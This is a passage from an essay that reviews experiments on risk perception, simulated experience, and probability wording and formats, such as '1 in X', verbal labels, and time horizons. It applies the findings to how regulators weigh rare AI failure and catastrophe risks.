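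The effect, if it is real, depends on people hearing about quiet periods. Participants received a report every round, whereas newspapers rarely report that no earthquake happened. A regulator who receives a monthly report of "no serious incidents" is in a similar position to the participants with full news. But a regulator who hears only about incidents, as officials will under New York's 72-hour rule, may come to think that failures are more common than they are.

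The experiments also show that a visible table of risks can do little to deter people from taking them. Liang and colleagues pooled data from 841 participants in seven experiments. When all three villages paid the same on average, people chose a risky one 59% of the time. When larger losses made the risky villages pay 25% less on average, people still chose them 48% of the time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the table may even have reassured people by reminding them that disasters were rare.

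A disaster changed people's behavior mainly when it hit them directly. In the village with rare, widespread disasters, the share of people who moved house rose by 53 percentage points after a disaster damaged their own house, but by only 14 points after one damaged their neighbors' houses but not their own. Disasters in another village made no clear difference. The reaction was also brief. In the round after their first loss, 70% of people moved, but two rounds later only 20% did, and many who had moved to safety eventually returned to a risky village.

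### One option described, the other sampled

Sometimes people are given a stated probability for one option and sampled outcomes for another. An official might have read hundreds of transcripts from one model but have only a stated failure rate for its proposed replacement. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied such decisions in a laboratory experiment with 219 students and an online experiment with 248 adults, reported in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (2025).

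Participants made 112 choices between pairs of gambles, including four that checked whether they were paying attention. One group read descriptions of both gambles, and another drew samples from both. In the mixed group, people read a description of one gamble and drew samples from the other. The researchers counted how often people chose as if they gave extra weight to the rarest outcome, and fitted a weighting formula of the kind used in prospect theory. The last column below applies the fitted formula to a 10% chance:

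| Group | Choices that favored the rarest outcome (students, online) | Implied weight on a 10% chance (students, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Both described | 49%, 53% | 14%, 16% |
| Both sampled | 55%, 56% | 18%, 19% |
| One of each | 52%, 53% | 16%, 16% |

The students who sampled gave rare outcomes more weight than those who read descriptions, the reverse of the usual gap. The online difference was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Tiede and colleagues attribute the reversal to people drawing more samples than usual and to most problems involving two gambles instead of a gamble and a safe option. Their earlier online experiment with 246 people, who drew fewer samples, found the usual gap.

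People in the mixed group treated rare outcomes about the same whether they had read about the gamble or sampled it. Students' choices favored the rarest outcome 51% of the time when it belonged to the described gamble and 53% when it belonged to the sampled one. Among online participants, both figures were 53%. The fitted weights for the two gambles did not clearly differ either, and people had no general preference for the described or the sampled gamble. When the researchers included everyone who had failed their attention checks, students gave rare outcomes slightly more weight in the sampled gamble.

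Tiede and colleagues think people who compare two options put both on a common scale. If so, an official who compares a familiar model with a new one may judge their risks more consistently than two officials who each study one model. But a common scale cannot correct for a failure that never appeared in the transcripts. In a simulation based on the students' results, the mixed group's gap was 1.5 points with 20 draws from the sampled gamble and 4.9 points with five.

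No participant in these experiments had both a description and a sample of the same gamble, so the results don't show which source people would rely on more if they had both. Tiede and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did have both and relied mainly on what they had experienced.

### A regulator after six quiet months

Hertwig and Wulff argue that the effect of a warning depends on the experience people already have. In one of their examples, someone would need 6,418 sexual partners for an even chance of catching syphilis, at US rates for 2018 and assuming that one contact with an infected person is enough. Nearly everyone's experience of unprotected sex therefore seems to contradict warnings about the disease. Similarly, Mount Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, and nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around it despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money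 to leave.

No experiment has tested this account on people who regulate AI, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose an official approves a model whose developer rates the catastrophic risk "very low." After six months without a disaster, the developer raises its rating to "low," as Anthropic did in August. The rating and the lack of disasters had both been reassuring, but now they conflict. The new rating is like the late warning in Barron's experiments, because the official has already made decisions and seen them turn out well. It should make her more cautious, but not as cautious as a colleague who reads it on her first day.

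The official would be right to rely on the months without a failure if the question were about a failure rate. Suppose the developer had stated that the model deletes records once in 10,000 runs, and 100,000 independent runs then passed without a deletion. If the stated rate were correct, the chance of seeing no deletions would be about 1 in 22,000. She should conclude that the stated rate is too high or that the logs are missing deletions.

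Six months without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that one is unlikely. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, so her average estimate is 5.05%. Six months without one would be 99.95% likely in the first case and 94.9% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the more dangerous case should fall from 50% to 48.7%, and her average estimate from 5.05% to 4.92%. If she becomes much less worried than this small change justifies, she is giving the record too much weight.

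This mistake is easier to make when people think one day at a time. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate the effect of a long safe period with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After 182 safe days, the rule gives a 99.5% chance that the next day will be safe, but only about a 50% chance that the next 182 days all will be.

The official differs from the participants in ways that could make her more cautious. They earned an extra 3 cents almost every time they took the risk, while she may gain nothing from another day without a failure. Barron's late warning also described a risk that had never changed, whereas a developer may raise its rating because a new model is more capable. If she understands this, she has good reason to set aside the old model's record.

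Her record may also include minor incidents and near misses. The village experiments suggest that these will affect her much less than a disaster her own agency has to answer for. After such a disaster, she might give the risk too much weight for a time. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased significantly, though not to its earlier level.

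## Trials of simulation tools in investment and medicine

Tools that simulate outcomes can give people years of experience in minutes, including bad outcomes they might not see in just a few years. Researchers have tested such tools on investors, patients, doctors and pharmacists. In most of these trials, the tools changed what people chose or later reported doing, but improved their estimates of the risk less reliably. In the largest set of investment experiments, the tools had almost no effect on choices or risk estimates.

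### The risk tool

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, asked people to divide an experimental portfolio between a risky fund and a risk-free one. The risky fund's returns came from a US stock index and averaged about 9% a year, compared with about 3% for the risk-free fund. People learned about the funds in one of four formats:

| Format | What the investor saw |
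|---|---|
| Numerical description | The expected return and its variability, in figures |
| Experience sampling | Possible returns, drawn one at a time |
| Graphical display | A graph of the whole distribution of returns |
| Risk tool | A combination of the other three |

An investor using the risk tool goes through these steps:

1. She chooses how to split her money between the two funds.
2. She draws possible outcomes of that split one at a time, for as long as she likes, and each one appears on a graph.
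3. The computer adds more draws at increasing speed until the graph shows the full distribution.
4. She tries other splits if she wants to, and then invests.

People who used the risk tool or experience sampling invested more in the risky fund. Those who used the risk tool also saw the fund as less risky, felt more confident about it and thought a loss was less likely. They estimated the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately. They were no less satisfied with their returns, and they took similar risks when they invested again.

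Participants' understanding did not improve in every respect. *The role of experience sampling and graphical displays* (Haisley, Kaufmann and Weber, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people who used the simulation underestimated the chance of a high gain.

Sampling error, a major cause of the gap in laboratory gambles, cannot easily explain the tool's effect. Users drew only about 15 outcomes themselves and could easily have missed a rare loss, but the computer then filled in the rest of the distribution.

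### Choosing again after 130 draws

In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015), each person chose an investment twice, before and after a simulation. In the main experiment, 105 students in Zurich read about a stock index, including its average yearly return of 8.2% and the ranges that contained 50%, 90% and 95% of returns. They then chose one of five investments, from a risk-free product to the index itself. Next they clicked through 30 random yearly returns of the index and 20 of each product, 130 draws in all, and chose again.

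About half of the students changed their choice. Some 35% moved to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one, although the draws only repeated what they had already read. The students also estimated the chances of several yearly returns, once after reading the description and once after the 30 draws from the index:

| Yearly return of the index | True chance | Median estimate after reading | Median estimate after 30 draws |
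|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

After reading, the typical student was too pessimistic about the index, and the draws partly corrected this. But for the worst outcome, a loss of more than 20%, the median estimate fell from nearly right to about half the true chance. Bradbury and colleagues still count this as an improvement because fewer students were far off, which reduced the average error from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Unlucky draws don't explain the low median, since a typical set of 30 draws contains three losses of more than 20%, a rate of 10%. The typical student seems to have given these losses less weight than they had in her own sample. A regulator would have more reason to worry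 about this underestimate than about the other errors.

Six further experiments with 430 students tested other explanations. In one, 80 students also saw a detailed bar chart of all the returns before their first choice. After the simulation, 38% of them still moved to a riskier product and 11% to a safer one. Another experiment reversed the order, with students using the simulation before they read the description. Their switches had no clear direction, which suggests that people don't simply take more risk the second time they choose. They also felt less well informed after reading the description than before.

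*Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (2016), by the same three researchers, examined what happens after the first decision. The main comparison included 551 German adults. People who read a description with a bar chart initially put 43.8% of their money into the risky asset, compared with 51.6% for those who sampled final outcomes. A third group, who also watched each investment rise and fall on the way to its final value, put in 49.8%, so seeing temporary losses did not clearly discourage people from investing in the risky asset.

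The participants then made 14 decisions, one a day, each representing half a year of investing. Those who had read the description gradually took more risk until they were taking as much as the others. Bradbury and colleagues conclude that a simulation works as a substitute for real investment experience. If the same holds for AI, a simulation might give an official on her first day the confidence she would otherwise gain from several uneventful years. Whether that is desirable depends on how accurately those years would have reflected the risk.

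### A replication with 3,804 people

In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) rebuilt the four formats, asked the original paper's first author for feedback on them, and ran four online studies in the United Kingdom. Participants divided a portfolio between a stock and a safe deposit in each of 20 periods. Some used one of the formats before they started, while others first invested for 20 periods without help. A control group never used the formats.

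The first two studies differed in how well experience reflected the risk. In a "kind" environment, what people see is representative of what can happen, while in a "wicked" one it misleads them. The kind stock returned an average of 2.16% per period, compared with 0.83% for the deposit. The wicked stock was the same except for a 2% chance in each period of losing about 70%, which reduced its average return to 0.72%. A person who holds the wicked stock for 20 periods has a 67% chance of never seeing a crash, and until one happens, the stock looks like a better investment than the deposit.

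These are the average shares of their money that people put into the stock:

| Format | Kind stock, no earlier investing | Wicked stock, no earlier investing | Kind stock, after 20 periods | Wicked stock, after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical description | 51% | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| Experience sampling | 50% | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Graphical display | 55% | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Risk tool | 53% | 56% | 52% | 48% |

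The control group invested 52% in the kind environment and 53% in the wicked one. None of the risk tool's reported benefits appeared with the kind stock, which most resembles the original experiment. The tool's users did not invest more than other people, see less risk, or feel more confident or better informed. Their estimates of the stock's return and of its chance of a loss did not differ from other people's either.

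People estimated the chance of loss poorly in every format. After the game, they estimated how often £100 in the stock would be worth less than £100 after 20 periods. If returns are independent and roughly normal apart from the crashes, the correct answer is about 12 times in 100 for the kind stock and about 41 for the wicked one. The average answers for the four formats ranged from 38 to 40 for the kind stock and from 37 to 41 for the wicked one. People rated the wicked stock as somewhat riskier on a seven-point scale, but they gave nearly the same estimates for both stocks, even though a loss was more than three times as likely with the wicked one.

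In the wicked environment, people who read the description invested most cautiously, especially if they had invested before. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the description revealed the rare loss better than the other formats did. But the format made no difference to people's first investment, so the caution must have developed as they played.

The description may also have worked because it gave the expected final value of £100 as £115.43 in the stock and £117.91 in the deposit, so a reader could see that the stock was worse on average without knowing why. Its ranges could easily leave out the crash. For someone who split £100 equally between the two, it gave a range of £91.96 to £108.74 for 95 out of 100 cases, but a crash would cost about £35. A developer that reports only a 95% range for the harm from its model could leave out a disaster in the same way.

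Sampling also has a drawback for such a stock, because a person would have to draw 149 single-period returns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

The third and fourth studies compared only the risk tool and the description, using the kind stock. The researchers improved the instructions in the third. In the fourth, they raised the bonus and removed the slider's starting position, which might have encouraged people to split their money equally. Risk tool users invested 55% in the third study and 54% in the fourth, compared with 53% and 50% for people who read the description.

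Including the first study, there are three comparisons with the kind stock. Risk tool users invested 2, 2 and 4 percentage points more, an average of roughly 3 points with a 95% interval from about zero to 6. A small effect is therefore possible, but an effect as large as the 8 points in the 2016 experiment is unlikely under these conditions.

Lejarraga and colleagues could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. Pay and participants were broadly similar, and restricting the analysis to the most attentive, engaged or financially expert participants did not change the results. Returns per quarter look smaller than returns per year, which may have made the stock less attractive. Another possible explanation is that the tool helps only when people expect to make a single decision. If so, it would be more useful to an official who approves a model once than to one who reviews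 it every quarter.

### When a description is hard to reason from

Simulation has worked better on problems where people have all the relevant numbers but struggle to combine them. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, studied when judgments based on experience are more accurate than those based on description. One of their problems was the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people refuse to believe this when they read the explanation. A simulation lets them play the game repeatedly and see how often switching wins.

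Soyer's *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* describes two experiments in which simulated outcomes improved the answers of both lay people and people with statistical training. One used seven well-known probability problems, and in the other people used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. In both, even people without training answered accurately after seeing simulated outcomes, and many preferred them. *Communicating forecasts* reports that trained and untrained people also preferred simulations to analytic descriptions of forecasts.

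Some AI safety figures are similarly hard to reason from. Suppose that a model fails in 1 run out of 1,000, and that an automated monitor flags 90% of the failures but also 5% of the clean runs. Fewer than 2% of flagged runs are then failures, because 10,000 runs would produce 9 flagged failures and about 500 false alarms. Many readers will assume that a flagged run is probably a failure. An official who drew simulated flagged runs one at a time would soon notice how few of them were failures.

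Readers don't need to combine probabilities to understand a single failure rate, such as 0.01% of runs. The benefits Hogarth and Soyer found are therefore more likely to apply to figures that combine several probabilities, such as the chance of at least one failure in a year of use.

### Vaccines and opioids

In medicine, researchers have compared simulations with written information among people making real decisions about their own health or their patients'. In *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were undecided about COVID-19 vaccination to a text or an interactive simulation. Both showed how many out of 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people of each age group would catch the disease, need hospital or intensive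 care, or die, along with the vaccine's possible side effects.

Afterwards, 19.5% of those who used the simulation had become more willing to be vaccinated, compared with 15.3% of those who read the text. The difference was larger for views of the vaccine's benefits and harms, which became more favorable among 32.6% of the simulation group and 18.0% of the text group. Slightly fewer people in the simulation group became less willing or took a less favorable view, but chance could explain both differences.

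At the start, 55% of the simulation group thought that the harms outweighed the benefits, compared with 48% of the text group. Wegwarth and colleagues argue that this difference may have led them to underestimate the simulation's effect, but people who start with a more negative view also have more room to become positive. The researchers adjusted for the difference. They did not ask people to estimate probabilities or check whether anyone later got vaccinated, so the trial shows that attitudes changed but not that people understood the numbers better.

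Wegwarth also led four randomized trials on strong opioids for long-term pain not caused by cancer. *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks* (Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) covers 300 patients. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) covers 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists. *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues, 2021) covers 300 pharmacists.

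Half of the people in each trial saw a fact box, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients, and moved the mouse over each figure to reveal it. The other half pressed a play button and watched a simulation of the benefits and harms developing over 12 months of treatment. The simulation is closer to an animated chart than to the random draws of the investment tools.

| Participants | Estimates right after the information | What they reported nine months later |
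|---|---|---|
| Patients | Slightly more accurate with the fact box | 57% had reduced or stopped opioids after the simulation, 41% after the fact box |
| General practitioners | No clear difference | Strong opioids for 18 in 100 patients after the simulation, 21 after the fact box |
| Pain specialists | No consistent difference | Strong opioids for 23 in 100 patients after the simulation, 25 after the fact box |
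| Pharmacists | More accurate with the fact box | No difference between the groups in how often they recommended other treatments |

The pharmacists made large errors even with the better format. About 41 out of 100 patients get substantial pain relief from long-term opioid use, but before seeing this figure the pharmacists guessed 84 on average. Right after seeing it, those with the fact box still guessed 67, and those with the simulation guessed 73.

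The two formats did equally well with patients at first, with 55% of the simulation group and 51% of the fact box group considering a change in their opioid use right after seeing the information. Nine months later, the simulation group was ahead by 15 percentage points. Wegwarth and colleagues think that watching the harms build up over time may have motivated people to act. If so, the difference may be due to extra information instead of the format, because the fact box did not show the harms building up.

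All of the behavior was self-reported, and many people did not answer the second survey. If none of the patients who dropped out had changed anything, the figures would be 45% and 34%, a difference that chance could just about explain. Before the doctors reported what they had done, they also saw the intentions they had stated nine months earlier, which may have made their answers look more consistent. For the pharmacists, the evidence for the simulation comes from changes within each group, which is weaker than evidence from a difference between the groups.

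Few of the 150 pharmacists used the simulation as its designers had hoped. Only 2 ran it more than once, and 13 used its filters to look at particular harms. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that health workers under pressure during the pandemic found a familiar table easier to use. Officials with many documents to review might well find a table easier too.

### Understanding a risk and accepting it

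People can understand a risk better without becoming more willing to accept it, and the reverse is also possible. In the vaccine trial, health workers, who were subject to a vaccination mandate, were more likely than other participants to come to see the vaccine's benefits and harms more favorably, but only about half as likely to become more willing to be vaccinated. Among the patients with chronic pain, the fact box led to slightly better estimates, while the simulation led to more change in reported behavior. Measuring only one of these outcomes would have given a misleading picture of the format.

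The simulations led investors to take more risk and patients to take less. Both groups had started with mistaken beliefs, as investors feared losses too much and patients trusted opioids too much. The simulations moved their beliefs toward the built-in figures, which came from past market returns and a systematic review of medical studies. For an AI catastrophe, the figures would come from somebody's judgment, and if that estimate were ten times too low, a persuasive simulation would make officials' beliefs less accurate.

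The investment researchers had reasons to treat greater risk-taking as an improvement. The risky asset paid more on average, people had overestimated its losses, and they did not regret their choices. Bradbury and colleagues add that they wanted to help people choose in line with their own preferences, not to push them into taking risks.

These reasons are much weaker for a regulator. An investor who takes more risk collects the extra return and bears the extra loss, while a regulator who approves a riskier model exposes other people to the harm. The regulator's lack of regret would also be poor evidence that the decision was right. If a failure has a 1-in-10,000 chance, 9,999 out of 10,000 regulators who accept the risk will have nothing to regret, even if accepting it was a mistake.

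The number of draws also matters more for a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The Zurich students could expect to see about 12 large losses in 130 draws from the index. An official who made 130 draws for the rarer failure would almost certainly see none and might feel reassured. The risk tool would help a little by completing the distribution, but a bar for 1 outcome in 10,000 would be almost invisible on its graph.

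Researchers could test each format at two levels of risk to see whether it improves understanding or only makes people more accepting. Better understanding should widen the gap in approval between safe and dangerous models, while greater acceptance should raise approval of both. The replication's two stocks allow a rough version of this test, although the comparison is between separate studies. People new to the game who read the description invested 51% in the good stock and 47% in the bad one. Those who used the risk tool invested 53% in the good stock and 56% in the bad one.

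## Experiments on wording, number formats and single cases

Most trials of simulation tools compare a simulation with one description of the risk, but a developer can describe the same risk in many ways. Readers may treat a very small number as zero, disagree widely about what "very unlikely" means, and worry more about "1 in 200" than about "5 in 1,000." So whether people give a stated probability too much weight depends partly on how the writer states it.

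### When all small numbers look alike

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people who were told the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant could distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones. People found this very hard without help. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that the average amount people would pay for insurance was the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same at 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these probabilities.

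Prospect theory's weighting formula does not predict this, since it gives a 1-in-100,000 loss about 24 times the weight of a 1-in-10-million loss.

The flat payments also make it hard to say whether people overweight very small risks. The fair premium for a risk of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times the fair premium for a risk of 1 in 10 million, so people who pay the same for both could appear to overweight the risk in an experiment that uses the smaller one and underweight it in an experiment that uses the larger one.

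Kunreuther and colleagues explain their results by evaluability, the idea that people struggle to judge a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. Even with two probabilities to compare, people in one study that Sunstein cites said they would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large. These were survey answers, and Sunstein expects people to respond more to such differences in real markets.

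Some people ignore a small risk altogether. In laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties, many participants bid nothing for cover against an unlikely loss, according to *High Stakes Decision Making*. Sunstein reports that responses tend to fall into two groups, with some people paying little or nothing and others paying far more than the average loss. Suppose 80 out of 100 people pay nothing and the other 20 pay ten times the average loss. The average payment is then twice the average loss, so a researcher who looked only at the average payment would conclude that people overweight the risk, although most of them ignored it.

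Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible for one person but wrong for a regulator. Sunstein points out that a risk of 1 in 500,000 deserves attention if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them would be harmed.

Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. People seemed to need comparisons with other risks at different points on the probability scale, so that they could draw on their own feelings about those risks. One comparison was with deaths in car accidents.

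Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend comparing judged probabilities with familiar events such as coin flips. For example, a probability between 25% and 50% falls between the chances of getting two heads in two flips and one head in one flip. Coin flips are less helpful for rare failures, because few people have any feeling for the difference between 13 heads in a row (about 1 in 10,000) and 23 (about 1 in 10 million). Wilson and colleagues also propose an "AI Risk Report Card" for presenting results to decision-makers, but have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

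### What readers take "very low" to mean

Developers can describe tiny probabilities in words instead of numbers, but different readers interpret the same words differently. In a paper for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Budescu (2016) warned that writers who underestimate these differences can create "an illusion of communication." Many organizations have responded by defining their phrases numerically.

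The definitions sometimes differ. On the IPCC's scale, which appears in TU Delft's *Verbal Ambiguity and Numerical Uncertainty*, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. In the US intelligence agencies' standard, it means 5% to 20%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" under the intelligence standard but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

The IPCC's scale does not include "low" or "very low," and a developer that adopted it would gain little precision about rare catastrophes. The scale's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely," covers everything below 1%, so it applies to both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance.

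Definitions also help only if readers see them at the right moment. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 adults. According to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the data, participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing a phrase such as "very unlikely." One group saw the phrase's official probability range in brackets after it. Others could open a table of definitions in a new window or hold the cursor over the phrase to see its range, and a control group saw no numbers.

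Readers' interpretations matched the official standard 32% of the time in the control group and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets. Neither the separate table nor the cursor method substantially improved agreement. A developer that defines "very low" in a glossary should therefore expect little benefit. Even with a number next to the label, some disagreement would remain, since about a third of interpretations still missed the range.

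Studies of drug side effects suggest that people who see only words overestimate small risks. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* combined 19 comparisons from 10 studies. People's average estimates were 10 percentage points higher when they read that a side effect was "rare" than when they read a number, and 11 points higher for "uncommon." On European drug leaflets, "rare" means fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, so an error of 10 points would be at least a hundred times the true rate. Even in the groups that received numbers, only 9% to 50% of people gave the correct probability.

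*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people estimated risks lower and more accurately when they saw a number alongside the words describing the risk. The difference was greatest for low probabilities, which matter most here.

Other experiments suggest that words can make a rare event seem impossible. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. For example, they took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had.

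The same document describes a later experiment on the order of words and numbers. When people read "unlikely" or "unlikely [20% chance]," they tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When they read "20% chance [unlikely]," their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. If this also holds for much smaller probabilities, "below 0.1% a year (very low)" would be a better format than "very low (below 0.1% a year)."

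In these studies, people who estimated a percentage from a word guessed too high, while people who were asked which outcome a word described often chose one that never happens. The studies therefore don't show whether "very low" makes officials too worried or too relaxed. Both errors were smaller when people had a number, particularly when it came before the word.

What people say a label means also depends on how researchers ask them. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 54% of avalanche forecast users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency. Only 16% to 18% did so when they answered with a percentage chance or a degree of certainty. An agency that asked its staff what "very low" means could get quite different answers if it changed the form of the question.

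AI models that summarize risk reports could add another layer of wording. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models sets of sampled probabilities and asked them to choose phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain." The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They were worse at describing how uncertain an estimate was. Giving them the exact summary figures did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, and the lowest central probability was 5%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how today's best models would describe a 1-in-10,000 risk.

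### "1 in 10,000" or 0.01%

Even when a developer gives a number, its format can affect how large the risk seems. In seven experiments, *The 1-in-X Effect* found that people saw "1 in 200" as bigger and more alarming than the equivalent "5 in 1,000."

Later research largely supports this. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on health risks, published up to 2020. They judged the evidence strong that "1 in X" makes a risk seem more likely or more worrying than a percentage or a rate such as "5 in 1,000". Of the 22 findings they used to assess this effect, 16 showed it. They also found at least moderate evidence that the format influences what people do or intend to do about their health. They found no general difference between percentages and rates.

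Two experiments with estimates of the size of the effect disagree about percentages and rates, but agree about "1 in X." The figures below are differences from the percentage format, in points on each study's own scale:

| Format | *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* | *From numerical to empathy*, small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "X in 100" | 11 higher | 14 lower |
| "1 in X" | 30 higher | 10 higher |

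*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* made this comparison with risks as low as 0.1% and found weak evidence that the formats differed less at that level. *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment on communication between doctors and patients, has imprecise estimates. A developer who writes "1 in 10,000" instead of "0.01%" may therefore make readers more concerned, but the difference could be smaller than the table shows.

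Researchers don't know why the effect occurs. It may occur because "1 in 50" makes people picture an individual victim. Savadori (2025) found that the effect did not depend on how much empathy the format evoked, how relevant the risk was to the reader, or how easily people could think of examples.

People also sometimes prefer a 9-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance, because they compare 9 with 1 and neglect the denominators. If so, "10 in 100,000" should seem more alarming than "1 in 10,000," while the 1-in-X effect predicts the opposite. The health studies support the 1-in-X effect, at least for people who see one risk in one format. In a table of several failure rates, however, "1 in X" has the drawback that a larger X means a smaller risk. Using a common denominator avoids this problem.

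Extra decimal places may also raise concern, though the evidence Ancker and colleagues report for this is weak and comes from a single finding. Either way, a developer has little reason to report a rate of 0.0137% if its sample can't support that precision.

### Stating the risk over a longer period

The chance of dying on a single car trip is about 1 in 4 million, according to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article about the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who read this probability as a decimal said they would not wear a seat belt. But people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about 1 in 140 dies in a car accident. (Multiplying 50,000 trips by 1 in 4 million gives about 1 in 80, so these figures are rough.) Slovic suggested that drivers might wear seat belts if they thought about a lifetime of trips.

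Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to buy flood insurance when they read the probability of a flood over 30 years instead of one. Participants could pay 450 units of experimental money for insurance or accept a 1% chance of losing 45,000, so the premium equaled the average loss. One participant in every 100 played for real money, with up to $95 at stake. Before anyone had seen a loss, the share who bought insurance was 15.2 percentage points higher among those who read the 30-year probability of 26% than among those who read the one-year probability. The effect was only 5.7 points among people from flood-prone areas of the United States, perhaps because 72% of them bought insurance even with the one-year figure.

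The length of the longer period made little difference. A further experiment compared several periods with the one-year figure:

| Period | Chance of at least one flood | Increase in people buying insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14.1 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 16.0 points |
| 30 years | 26% | 17.3 points |
| 200 years | 87% | 16.8 points |

The stated probability rose from 5% to 87%, but the last column barely changed, probably because people respond less to a probability's size over longer periods. For the agent that deletes records, stating the risk for a month of use instead of a single run might therefore change decisions more than stating it for a year instead of a month. This is only a guess, since a flood risk of 1% a year is a hundred times the agent's failure rate per run. There is little other evidence to check it against, as Ancker and colleagues found only two results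 on time periods in the health research they reviewed.

When Chaudhry and colleagues raised the premium to nearly three times the average loss, stating the probability over the longer period still increased insurance purchases by about 13 percentage points, so the additional purchases were not necessarily better decisions. Across all rounds, people who saw both the one-year and the 30-year probability bought insurance 3.0 points more often than those who saw only the one-year figure, and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure.

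Splitting a risk into parts can make it seem smaller. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people who saw several separate probabilities of an outcome judged it less likely than people who saw the single total. The reduction was large among participants who did not mention the total when explaining their answers, and absent among those who did. Most judgments were above 50%, far higher than the probability of a rare failure. Still, a developer that lists separate risks from several kinds of misalignment, as Anthropic did in August, could easily avoid the problem by also stating the total.

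### A failure story next to a rate

Readers often see a selected failure transcript alongside a number, such as the count of runs that went wrong. In a study of a similar combination, *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) told 277 German students that either 5% or 40% of people suffered side effects from a vaccine against an invented disease. The students then read 20 short personal accounts, one per page, of which either one or eight described side effects.

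The statistic and the stories thus varied over the same range, so the researchers could compare their influence directly. These are the standardized effects, where a larger number means more influence:

| What the students judged | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of side effects, in percent | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability of side effects, on a scale of seven phrases | 0.56 | 0.16 |
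| How risky the vaccine was | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The stories changed how risky the vaccine felt to the students much more than they changed the students' percentage estimates. Those estimates followed the statistic closely, so the students had not forgotten it. The feeling of risk was also the best predictor of whether they intended to get vaccinated. A vivid failure transcript might likewise lead an official to give too much weight to a failure rate she remembers correctly, and testing her memory would not reveal the problem.

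Stories raised people's sense of risk more than they lowered it. Eight bad accounts shown with a 5% statistic had a stronger effect than one bad account shown with a 40% statistic. Clean transcripts may therefore reassure readers less than failure transcripts alarm them. Long runs of safe outcomes did make people bolder in the button experiments, but those participants saw far more outcomes than the number of transcripts anyone is likely to read.

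Ancker and colleagues also found moderate to strong evidence that adding anecdotes to numbers changes how likely or worrying a health risk seems and what people do or intend to do. They caution that many such studies measure immediate reactions rather than lasting behavior. A transcript's effect on an official might therefore fade before she has to decide.

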